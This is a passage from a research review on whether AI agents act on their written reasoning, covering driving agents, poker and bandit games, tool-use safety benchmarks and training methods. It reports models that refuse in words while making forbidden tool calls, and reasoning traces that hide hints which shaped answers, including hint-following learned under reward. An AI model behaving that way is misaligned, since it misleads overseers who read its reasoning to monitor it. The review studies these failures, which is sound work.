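The fall from 92.56 to 54.56 without priors is the largest effect in the study, and Song and colleagues treat it as major evidence for their hypothesis. But a three-second path depends physically on the car's current speed. A car at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, and a car at 7 covers 21. An agent that misjudges its speed by just over 2 metres per second will therefore miss by more than the 6 metres the open-loop score allows, even if it correctly decides to hold a steady speed. The camera images show only one moment, so they give little indication of speed.

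The researchers also removed the priors in steps. Removing the history lowered the open-loop score by 9.7 points. Removing the car's current state as well, which is the information any planner would need most, lowered it by another 25.1 points, and removing the route point lowered it by 3.1 more. Song and colleagues interpret the bigger drop in hard scenarios as heavier use of the shortcut, but speed and direction are also harder to guess when a car is turning or changing lanes.

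Even a faithful agent would perform worse without its priors, because it could get the decision to slow down from its trace but would still need its priors for the starting speed.

The study does not include an agent with images but neither reasoning nor priors. Comparing such an agent with the one that scored 54.56 would show whether reasoning helps without the priors as an easy cue.

Removing the reasoning during training produces a different agent. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that comparing agents trained with and without reasoning tests whether learning to write reasoning improves planning, but not whether a given agent's path depends on the content of its trace. Two agents could score equally well even if one follows its trace and the other never writes one.

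### Contradicting the agent

#### A different decision

Swapping the decision is a more direct test because it changes only the agent's text. If the agent had followed the new decisions, many plans should have become much worse. The scores fell by only 0.17 points in the open-loop test and 0.21 in the closed-loop test. This is good evidence that the stated decision doesn't control the plan.

This result is weaker evidence that the trace has no influence at all. The swap changed only the coarse decision, so the agent still had its earlier analysis of the lanes and traffic, which supported the original plan. An agent that used the whole trace could reasonably give less weight to one conclusion that contradicted the rest.

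The open-loop score would also miss a mild response. A car that brakes at 1 metre per second squared for three seconds ends up 4.5 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed. That is within the 6-metre limit, so an agent could obey an instruction to slow down gently and still pass. The score would be much more likely to detect a left turn in place of a right turn, or a hard stop from high speed.

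#### A false sideways velocity

Song and colleagues also devised two tests, which they call causal probes, that change the priors but not the images. In one, they added a sideways velocity equal to 10% of the car's speed and measured how far the end of the plan moved. It moved about 8.7 metres for an agent trained with reasoning and then GRPO, and 7.6 metres for one trained with Omnidrive, a method that uses counterfactual questions to reduce reliance on priors. Both distances are more than the width of a lane.

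Some movement is reasonable, since a car that really had this velocity would drift sideways. At speed v, the drift after three seconds would be

0.1v × 3 = 0.3v

The car would have to be travelling at 29 metres per second, or about 105 kilometres per hour, to drift 8.7 metres. Cars move much more slowly when turning at junctions or waiting for pedestrians, so the agents seem to have overreacted. They may have taken the sideways velocity as the start of a turn. Cars hardly slide sideways in normal driving, so the altered input was also unlike the agents' training data.

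This probe shows that the plans are sensitive to the stated velocity, but in most scenes it says little about the trace. An agent could follow a decision to continue straight and still misjudge the path because of a false velocity. One published example is more revealing. The car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians present, and the agent wrote that it should stay stopped. After the researchers added a sideways velocity, it still wrote this, but it planned to swerve. Here the plan contradicted the decision itself. (A tenth of a stationary car's speed is zero, so the researchers must have chosen the offset differently in this case.)

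#### A mirrored history

In the other probe, the researchers left the car's current state unchanged but reversed the sideways part of its past path, so that a car that had merged from the left appeared to have merged from the right. Both agents consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. In the outputs the researchers inspected from the agent with reasoning, the trace often contained a correct argument for one direction while the plan went the other way.

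This is the study's clearest evidence of an action shortcut. In these cases the reasoning trace followed the images while the plan followed the written history, so the history must have influenced the plan without going through the stated decision. The contradiction is artificial and would occur on the road only if something like a faulty sensor misreported the car's motion. But when the images and the history agree, an agent with this shortcut could produce reasoning that matches its plan, and people reading its output would not notice the shortcut.

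#### Attention to the trace

Song and colleagues also measured attention in the GRPO-trained agent while it wrote its path. In the final layer, 27% of attention went to the priors, 19% to the reasoning, 2% to the images, and the rest to other text. They conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected.

The numbers don't support such a strong statement. The reasoning received more attention than the priors in the shallow layers (17% against 12%) and the middle layers (21% against 18%). And as with the household agents, attention doesn't measure influence. The swap and the mirrored history are better evidence because they show what happened to the plan when the agent's input changed.

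### Is the training method responsible?

In the main experiment, the agents learned to write reasoning and plans together. To check whether this caused the problem, Song and colleagues trained another agent in two stages, first to write reasoning and then to plan from the input and the reasoning it had generated. This agent scored 91.64 and 91.45 with priors, and 49.61 and 74.62 without them.

This control is useful because the planner was trained on traces like those it would have when driving. But the comparison again removes the car's speed, so it can't show whether the agent used its reasoning. Swapping the decisions in this agent's traces would have been more informative.

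The researchers then tried GRPO on 1,000 new samples. They rewarded accurate positions and velocities and the correct output format, but not whether the plan followed the reasoning. GRPO slightly lowered the scores of the agent that had already learned to reason, to 92.25 and 91.74. It raised the original Qwen model's scores from 31.50 and 36.99 to 77.84 and 84.51.

Without priors, the GRPO-trained Qwen model scored 27.84 and 55.44. Its open-loop score was well below the original model's, but its closed-loop score was higher, although the collision rate rose from 10% to 20%. Song and colleagues incorrectly describe both scores as well below the original's.

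They also tested a reward for traces that mentioned the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered to the decision. The agents learned to mention more than 70% of these on average, but a false sideways velocity still moved the end of the plan by 5.77 metres for the agent that began with supervised training and by 4.42 metres for the one that didn't. More accurate descriptions of the scene did not make the plans robust, which is unsurprising because an agent could earn the new reward by describing a red light correctly and still earn the old ones by planning from its priors.

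#### A model without driving training

The sideways velocity also shifted the plans of GPT-4o, which the researchers did not fine-tune, by 2.55 metres on average. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the disconnect affects large closed models too, which would mean that fine-tuning is not its only cause.

The result shows that a model can rely on a stated velocity without training on driving recordings. But 2.55 metres is exactly the drift that the formula above gives for a car travelling at 8.5 metres per second, or about 31 kilometres per hour, so GPT-4o may have done sensible arithmetic with a false number. The fine-tuned agents moved further, so fine-tuning may have increased a normal dependence on velocity to an excessive level.

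### Reasoning written with the future in view

GPT-4.1 wrote DriveMind's reasoning traces after seeing the path the human driver was about to take. The researchers told it to sound predictive and not to mention that it knew the future. People checked about 5,000 samples to see whether the description matched the scene, whether the reasoning was logical and whether it agreed with the driver's path. They sent back only two. A trace could pass all three checks even if nobody could have reached its decision from the images and priors alone.

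*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticises driving datasets in which the reasoning is written after seeing the whole clip, because the writer can then cite events that the driver couldn't yet observe.

As with the phone agents, the traces came from a writer that knew the answer, so they should have been useful during training. If the driving agents still learned to plan without them, the traces may have been too vague. "Gradually adjusting speed" does little to help an agent predict a position to the nearest centimetre when the priors already give the speed and its recent trend. Each point in the path also helps predict the next, so once the agent has written the first few, it can continue the curve without referring back to its reasoning. A trace that named a target speed and lane position would better test whether agents can learn to plan from text.

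### What a fairer test would use

A fairer test would leave the agent its speed, edit the agent's own reasoning and measure how far the path moves. Manalu and colleagues ran this test on agents that other teams had trained. Because an agent may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the movement this caused.

The table gives their results for two agents, AutoVLA and ORION, on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset. Each number is how far the path moved on average, in metres, beyond the movement caused by the paraphrase. The last row gives the movement when the researchers blanked the cameras.

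| Change | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasoning | 0.450 | 0.178 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.393 | 0.194 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.196 | −0.018 |
| Negate the decision | 0.016 | 0.107 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.37 | 2.41 |

Removing the reasoning text affected both agents more than changing its meaning did. Inserting another scene's decision moved AutoVLA's path by about a centimetre, which agrees with the result of Song and colleagues' swap. Yet AutoVLA's path usually matched its unedited reasoning, going in the stated direction in 187 of the 202 scenes where it planned to go left or right.

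However, distance alone can mislead, so a test should also check whether the path moves in the direction the new text implies. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted one of ORION's own braking traces while it drove along an empty road. This shortened the planned distance over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average, as the text implied. But shuffling the words shortened it by almost as much (0.429 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by nearly twice as much (0.846 metres), so the text's meaning apparently didn't influence the plan.

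The choice of scenes matters as much as the measurement. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, note that scenes an agent already handles dominate average scores, and they separately analysed 300 of 888 clips where their agent had strayed more than 30 metres from the human's path. For DriveMind, good scenes would be ones where continuing the car's recent motion would be wrong, such as when a light has just turned red. Junctions with several safe routes would also help, because an agent could then obey a changed decision without planning a crash. Foutter and colleagues' condition that the words "turn right" must produce a right turn would be reasonable at such junctions.

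Removing competing inputs can show whether an agent is able to use its reasoning trace at all. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent called OpenREAD five contradictory rationales for one scene, including emergency braking, rapid acceleration and turns in both directions. Its planned path hardly changed while it could see the road. The rationales had some effect when the researchers hid the images, and the paths spread out clearly when they also hid the car's motion history, so OpenREAD was able to use the rationales. Other driving agents, including Karnik and colleagues' Alpamayo 1.5, do respond to changed reasoning with the cameras on.

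## Do general-purpose models without this fine-tuning act on what they reason?

General-purpose models mostly act on their reasoning if it ends in a clear decision. When three of them played poker and wrote down each decision just before acting, they took a different action less than 2% of the time. Their mistakes usually came earlier, when they reached a decision that didn't follow from their own figures. Nobody had fine-tuned these models on recordings of the task, so they give a rough baseline for what such fine-tuning adds. Other studies found models that refused a request in words but carried it out with a tool, or that left an important influence out of their reasoning. Both failures differ from deciding on one action in the reasoning and then taking another.

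### Poker players that write down their decisions

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), check (pass), call (match the current bet) or raise. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played 200 hands each. DeepSeek-v4-pro, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering, played 50 because it was slower.

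Poker allows a program to compute a reference action for every decision. It needs two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand, which Wang's program estimated from 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/25 = 0.40, so calling is profitable on average if the player wins more than 40% of the time. The reference action was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

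One prompt told the model to think step by step, write a line such as "DECISION: call", and then output the action in a format the game software could read. Wang used two parsers to identify the model's conclusion and compare it with the action. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", and the other read the decision line.

| Model | Mismatch, free text | Share of free text parsed | Mismatch, decision line |
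|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 44% | 0.0% |

The published percentages and decision counts imply about 1 mismatch in 387 decisions for Claude, 8 in 441 for Gemini and none in 87 for DeepSeek. The free-text parser did badly because players mention several actions while they think, and it often picked the wrong one in sentences like "I could call here, but raising is stronger". DeepSeek's long traces mention the most options, and the parser gave it the highest mismatch rate even though DeepSeek never departed from its decision line.

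This is a reason for caution about any study that infers an agent's intention from prose, including the studies of gaps between reasoning and execution in phone agents. Dong and colleagues' trained evaluator should work better than a search for phrases, but it also made mistakes.

#### What the low mismatch rate leaves open

In poker, the decision line comes immediately before the action, so the model only has to copy one word. A phone agent has to turn "close the pop-up" into coordinates, which is much harder. We therefore can't use the low rate in poker to estimate how often a general model would miss the right button.

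It also doesn't show that the reasoning produced the decision, since Wang didn't edit the reasoning or the decision line to see whether the action changed.

The poker and phone tasks differ too much to attribute the difference between their rates to fine-tuning. The UI-TARS phone agents are a slightly closer comparison because they also state their next action at the end of each thought, and they still showed reasoning gaps of 2% to 11%. Either fine-tuning on actions weakened the link between reasoning and action, or phone actions are harder to match to a sentence. To find out which, someone would have to test one general model on phone tasks before and after this fine-tuning, with the same explicit decision line both times.

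### Conclusions that don't follow from the reasoning

Wang then ran a separate test to examine the step before the decision line. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. Of its 791 decisions, 60.6% matched the reference action.

Claude's inputs were usually reasonable, with an equity estimate within 0.15 of the simulated value on 68% of decisions. Among the errors Wang could interpret, 19% came from a badly wrong equity estimate and 16% were borderline cases. In the other 65%, Claude stated the rule correctly and gave plausible inputs but chose an action the rule didn't support.

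In one logged decision, Claude estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It wrote out the rule, which told it to raise if its equity was more than 0.05 above the pot odds. It correctly worked out the threshold:

0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

Claude's equity was 0.42 and the threshold was 0.30, so the rule required a raise. Claude instead wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" 0.30, concluded that a raise was not justified, and called.

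The action matches the stated decision, so this step passes a consistency check. Dong and colleagues would score it as "both wrong", because the trace and the action both choose a call and the reference is a raise. A model's actions can therefore often match its conclusions even when much of its reasoning is bad.

In 97% of these errors, the rule required a raise and Claude chose a more passive action. On average its equity was 0.22 above the threshold, so trouble with close comparisons can't be the main cause. Wang suggests that a qualitative judgment about the hand overrode the rule.

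#### Was the rule worth following?

The override may have been good poker. Pot odds show whether a call is profitable, but not whether a raise would be better. A raise risks more chips and may make players with weaker hands fold while those with stronger hands stay in, so a player with a 42% chance of winning could sensibly prefer to call. Wang acknowledges that the reference policy is a simplification, chosen because nobody can compute an exact optimal strategy for a multiplayer game of this size.

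If Claude knew this from its general training, it may have leaned towards a call when it saw the cards and then described the numbers to fit. The call might be reasonable, but the stated reason would be a rationalisation. This would resemble an action shortcut, except that the direct preference would have shaped the text as well as the action. A simple test would be to give Claude the same equity and pot odds without any cards.

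Wang also reports that putting the decision rule in the prompt didn't help. Under this prompt, 49% to 55% of actions matched the reference. Wang concludes that the models struggle to apply the rule rather than to remember it, but two features of the prompt weaken this conclusion. First, it told the models to fold if equity was below the pot odds and to "call or raise" if it was above, without saying which. A model that always called with a good hand would obey the prompt but often miss the reference action. Second, it told the models to estimate the numbers mentally and output only the action, so they wrote no reasoning.

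The four-line test did include the exact rule, but Claude's result (60.6%) was almost the same as when it simply reasoned step by step (61.0%). This is better evidence that knowing the rule wasn't enough, though it covers only one model.

### The knowing-doing gap

A model has a "knowing-doing gap" when it seems to know what it should do but does something else. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payouts. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

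A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each button a a value at step t:

UCB(a) = average reward from a + α√(ln t / N(a))

N(a) is the number of times the player has pressed the button, and α sets the weight given to exploration. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for buttons with none, so the method tries every button before it repeats any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a general model from Google, to write out this method, compute the values and act on them. The model played 64 games of 50 steps each. They counted it as "knowing" what to do if its calculations gave the highest value to the button whose true value was highest. They classed its choice of button as optimal if that button had the highest true value, and as greedy if it was only the best of those already tried.

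| Share of all decisions | Optimal | Greedy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

By these figures, the calculations were correct about 90% of the time, although the paper's text gives 87% in some places and 89% in another. After a correct calculation, the model made the greedy choice 64% of the time (58.1/90.3) and the optimal choice only 24% of the time.

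In the published example, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons after 11 steps. It correctly wrote that the other buttons had infinite values and added that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The action matched the written conclusion, although it may look as if the model ignored its own reasoning. The mistake was in going from the values to the conclusion, as in the poker example.

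Schmied and colleagues scored knowledge from the calculated values, not the conclusion, so their 64% doesn't measure how often the model acted against its stated decision. The knowledge test may also have been easy, because as long as some button is untried, the model only has to identify its value as infinite. In ordinary play with ten buttons, the same model left about a third untried after 50 steps.

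#### What training changed in the bandit game

Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on their own reasoning and actions. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12 percentage points more of the ten buttons. It also chose the most common action in its recent history less often. When that history contained few repetitions, it made this choice 35% of the time, down from 70%.

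They conclude that reinforcement learning narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, they trained only the smaller models and measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the values. The results show that the trained models explored more, but not that their actions followed their calculations more closely.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to fine-tuning with recorded actions. They recorded 32,000 games played by the UCB method and made two training sets, one with only the actions and one that also included the calculation before each action. Supervised fine-tuning on either set brought the 2-billion-parameter model close to UCB's performance, so the model could learn to play well directly from the history of presses and rewards, without writing any reasoning.

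The model trained with calculations could therefore have used an action shortcut. Researchers could test this by changing the values in its written calculation and checking whether it pressed a different button.

#### Knowing when to use a tool

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often a model correctly judges that a task needs a tool with how often it acts correctly. On tasks that always required an external tool, the rate of correct judgments exceeded the rate of correct actions by 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and by 2.0 for the version that reasons first.

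This suggests that reasoning helps a model turn a correct judgment into a tool call. But the two versions were also trained differently, and the difference can be near zero because two large mismatches of similar size cancel out. The same cancellation can make execution and reasoning accuracy equal in phone agents.

Some results described as a knowing-doing gap don't involve stated reasoning. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) checks whether models call tools only for questions they can't answer alone. They got this wrong on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, depending on the model. A model could make this mistake because it misjudges its own ability, without contradicting anything it wrote.

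Another problem, raised in *STOCKTAKE* (2026), is that an agent may do badly because it lacks information rather than because it fails to act on what it knows. The paper therefore compares the agent with a reference player that sees exactly the same observations. The bandit study largely meets this standard, since UCB uses only the past presses and rewards that the model could also see.

### When reasoning corrects the action

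The poker and bandit studies only observed what models wrote and did, whereas Mouseli and Moayedi changed the reasoning. As described earlier, they gave general Qwen models reasoning from a slightly different situation, and the models often moved a locked log file that they should have left alone.

They also compared actions with and without reasoning, and found that the models' own traces affected what the models did. Qwen3-8B correctly moved the unlocked file in 18 of 114 pairs of situations when it had to act at once, and in 45 when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 31 of 104 pairs without reasoning and 41 with it.

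The effect was clearest when an event partway through the task had locked or unlocked the file. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B went directly from the history to an action and tended to rely on the file's original status, moving it 17 times when it was now locked and only 4 times when it was now unlocked. With reasoning, the trace corrected this, and the model moved the file 4 times when it was now locked and 37 times when it was now unlocked.

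This is the best evidence here that a general model can act on its reasoning, because the reasoning changed the action and usually improved it. But the models were small and did only one kind of task, and general models don't always give priority to their reasoning. For example, GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned to drive, yet a false sideways velocity shifted its driving plans.

### Refusing in words and acting through a tool

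Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, and they mostly test this by reading what the models write. An agent that refuses in text may still call the tool that carries out the request.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of early 2026 in six regulated fields, such as finance and law. They gave the models simulated tools and requests for actions that the rules of each field forbade, and used system prompts that were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use. The tests produced 17,420 usable results, including some for legitimate requests. A case counted towards the benchmark's GAP rate if the final text contained a refusal and the agent had also attempted a forbidden call. These are the rates for the forbidden requests:

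| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 7% | 4% | 8% |

These rates are low partly because the GAP category includes only cases where the model refuses. Among GPT-5.2's refusals under the tool-encouraging prompt, 79.3% (211 of 266) came with a forbidden call. For Claude under the safety prompt, the figure was 1.0%.

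Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that the model wrote after all its tool calls. A model could have requested private records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. The request was still a violation, as they point out, but the refusal came after it, so this isn't a case of an agent reasoning towards one action and taking another.

Where the models' reasoning was visible, the problem again seemed to arise before they decided what to do. A keyword classifier labelled 222 of 254 unsafe Claude runs as cases where the model acknowledged the risk and then acted anyway. If the reasoning ended with a decision to go ahead, the tool call followed from it. Nobody checked the classifier's labels systematically, and it may have mistaken ordinary legal vocabulary for acknowledgment of risk.

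#### A refusal in a different conversation

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a follow-up test on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for chat and others for settings with tools. The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, they made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

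The refusal and the call come from separate runs, so no model contradicted itself within a single response. The wording also differed, in that only the tool versions named specific tools. The results show that a model's refusal in chat doesn't reliably predict what it will do as an agent. They provide little evidence about whether an agent follows its reasoning trace, since the models had no thinking step before they acted.

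Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a signal that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The signal was weaker in the tool setting than in chat for four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B. In most of those cases, the model made no tool call instead of a safer one. The signal behind refusals in chat therefore has some effect on actions, but most unsafe calls in four of the models had other causes too.

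*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports a similar separation between judgment and action in three open-weight models. Pushing a model's internal activations so that it judged an action as one to block changed its preference for that action much less than pushing them to change the preference directly. This comes closer than counting contradictions to testing whether the action depends on the judgment, because the experimenters changed the judgment and observed the effect on the action. If the judgment had controlled the action, the preference should have moved with it.

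In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) also reported agents that wrote refusals while proposing unsafe tool calls. Even when a system blocked these calls from running, the agents could propose more after refusing.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A trace can also mislead by leaving out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor had chosen A. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

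Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its reasoning and describe it more honestly. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time in most of the test settings.

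These traces often argue for the answer that the model gives. Suppose a hint points to C, and the model writes a long argument for C and answers C. A consistency check would find nothing wrong, because the trace and the answer agree. The answer may even depend on the trace. If someone replaced the argument with an equally good one for D, the model might answer D. The hint would then have worked by changing the argument, so the trace would be incomplete but would still have influenced the answer.

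A reasoning gap in a phone agent differs from an omitted hint because a careful reader could notice that the action doesn't match the reasoning, even without knowing why. When a model omits a hint, the reader sees a coherent argument and has no reason to look further. An agent with an action shortcut could fail in either way, but the 25% and 39% figures don't measure how often an action differs from the reasoning. The company notes that its questions were not hard enough to force the models to reason in writing, so the traces may have had little to do with some of the answers.

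The rates depend heavily on the method, as they did in poker. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and found that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the original rate. The paper suggests that its hints were more explicit and its judge more generous, and that the model may have changed. The model still did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that the hint influenced.

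#### Hints that arrive through tools

Agents get much of their information from tools, and one test suggests that their reasoning is less likely to acknowledge this information than information in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models for opinions, for example on a county vote about resettling refugees. Either the user's message or the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails, revealed what the user would like to hear, in identical wording.

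When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than checking for any mention of the hint. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the hint came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The share of all responses that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results. A second judge model produced different absolute rates but the same overall pattern.

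The researchers had already placed the tool call in the transcript, so the models didn't choose it. The models also wrote an opinion instead of taking an action. The test therefore covers only part of what an agent does.

Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when an answer had been tailored. When the preference was in the user's message, reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised its AUROC slightly, by 0.01 to 0.02. When the preference came from a tool, the reasoning gave no detectable benefit. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, benefited in both cases but was less accurate overall.

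## Can changes to supervised training, or a check before acting, tie actions to reasoning?

Changes to training can probably make actions depend more on reasoning, but the best evidence comes from question answering and from a robot whose plans are numbers instead of text. For agents that write reasoning traces, researchers have mostly measured task success, which improved both with less training on actions and with more. A check before acting can make a robot carry out its written plan more reliably, but this does harm if the plan is wrong.

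### Training less on the actions

Liu and colleagues concluded that practice at predicting actions strengthens the direct route from prompt to action, so they took some of that practice away. They picked 30% of the training examples at random and left the action tokens out of the loss for those examples, which they call masking. If x is the prompt and y the recorded response, the loss on a masked example is

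−Σ M(t) log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where M(t) is 1 for tokens in the reasoning trace and 0 for action tokens. The other 70% of examples keep the ordinary loss. The model still learns on every example to write the tag that opens an action, so it knows when to stop reasoning.

These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on kinds of task that it hadn't trained on, averaged over three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
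|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| SFT with masking | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO with masking | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The gain in ALFWorld is substantial. The gain in ScienceWorld is only two points, and scores there varied by about that much when Liu and colleagues changed the share of masked examples:

| Share masked | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
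|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The amount of masking matters surprisingly little. Masking 10% of examples at random is equivalent, on average, to multiplying the action part of the loss by 0.9, yet this slight reduction in action training produced six of the eight points gained in ALFWorld. Perhaps masking mainly reduces overfitting. For instance, if the same examples stay masked through all five passes over the data, the model can't memorise their actions.

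Masking also doesn't remove the incentive to take a shortcut. On the unmasked examples, the loss is still lowest when the model bases its action on whatever best predicts that action. In the earlier example where the screen was a more reliable cue than the trace, a model trained to minimum loss would follow the screen when the two conflicted, even with some examples masked. Masking could slow the growth of a shortcut, which may be enough in practice because developers rarely train to that minimum.

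Liu and colleagues also tried masking in GRPO. For 30% of the samples, they kept the advantage but applied it only to the reasoning trace. Training on a successful attempt then makes its reasoning more likely without directly strengthening the step from prompt and reasoning to action. Across two model sizes and three environments, scores rose by 2 to 8 points on unfamiliar tasks and by 0 to 4 points on familiar ones. The largest gain was again in ALFWorld, where Qwen3-4B rose from 0.44 to 0.52.

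#### What the masked agents relied on

Liu and colleagues tested whether masking changed the role of the trace by repeating their experiment with conflicting traces. This time, the agents became no more likely to stick to their prompt actions as training went on. This is encouraging because it means that training stopped weakening the trace's influence, but it does not show that training strengthened it. The published result is also for a truncation ratio of 0.1. If that is the share of the trace that the researchers inserted, the agents saw only its opening, which may not have named an action.

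The gap between scores with and without reasoning also widened in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, though not consistently in BFCL. A wider gap could mean that the agents made better use of their reasoning or that they got worse at acting without it. Their scores with reasoning rose, so the second explanation can't fully account for the change. Liu and colleagues call the wider gap supportive but not definitive, which seems right.

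### Training on reasoning that leads elsewhere

Paul and colleagues designed FRODO, one of the methods compared above, for question answering. It uses two models. The first writes the reasoning and is trained with DPO to prefer correct reasoning to reasoning that is irrelevant or leads to a different answer. The second reads the question and the reasoning, and gives the answer.

To train the second model, Paul and colleagues pair each question x with correct reasoning r, which leads to the answer y, and altered reasoning r′, which leads to another answer y′. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

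−log p(y | x, r)

−log p(y′ | x, r′)

max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)])

Here h is the score that the model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities. The third term pushes the score of the right answer to be at least 1 higher after the correct reasoning than after the altered reasoning. (The paper prints this term without the minus sign, which would push the model the other way.)

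With the second term, the same question appears with two different answers, and the model needs the reasoning to tell which one to give. If both versions are equally common, a model that ignores the reasoning can do no better than chance, with an average loss of 0.69, while a model that uses it can bring the loss close to zero. Recordings of phone use rarely contain this kind of contrast.

Paul and colleagues measured dependence directly with the swapped reasoning described earlier. T5-3B's accuracy fell by these amounts:

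| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with traces | 32.2 points | 29.2 points |
| FRODO | 39.9 points | 31.2 points |
| FRODO without the second term | 34.6 points | 28.7 points |

FRODO made the answers more sensitive to the reasoning, and most of the improvement came from the altered examples. Some of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy, because a model that gets more questions right has more correct answers to lose when its reasoning is changed. FRODO raised T5-3B's ordinary accuracy on StrategyQA from 65.1% to 82.1%.

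In Liu and colleagues' comparison, FRODO beat SFT with masking in ScienceWorld and BFCL but not in ALFWorld, and DPO with masking beat both in all three. These scores measure task performance, not whether FRODO also made the agents' actions depend on their traces. The DPO result is especially hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues used responses written for other, randomly chosen prompts as the ones to reject. A model can recognise such a response because it concerns the wrong task, without checking whether the response's action follows from its reasoning.

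A phone agent trained on altered examples would tap Cancel whenever that was the action in its trace, even if the user wanted to confirm. Faithfulness requires this, but it also makes an incorrect trace more dangerous. Paul and colleagues address that risk by training FRODO's first model to write correct reasoning, and a developer adapting FRODO for agents would need to do the same.

### Training more on the actions

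Yang and colleagues went in the opposite direction from Liu and colleagues, since they believed that long traces leave a model with too little practice at tapping precisely. Their recipe, GUI-Libra, begins with the two data filters described earlier. They then include each remaining example twice, once with its trace and once with only the command. Finally, they give the command more weight in the loss:

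−[log p(c | x) + 2 log p(a | x, c) + 4 log p(g | x, c, a)] / (|c| + 2|a| + 4|g|)

In this formula, c is the trace, g is the coordinates, a is the rest of the command, and the vertical bars stand for the number of tokens. For a 210-token trace followed by a 70-token command that includes 10 coordinate tokens, the weights reduce the trace's share of the loss from 75% to 57% and raise the coordinates' share from under 4% to 11%.

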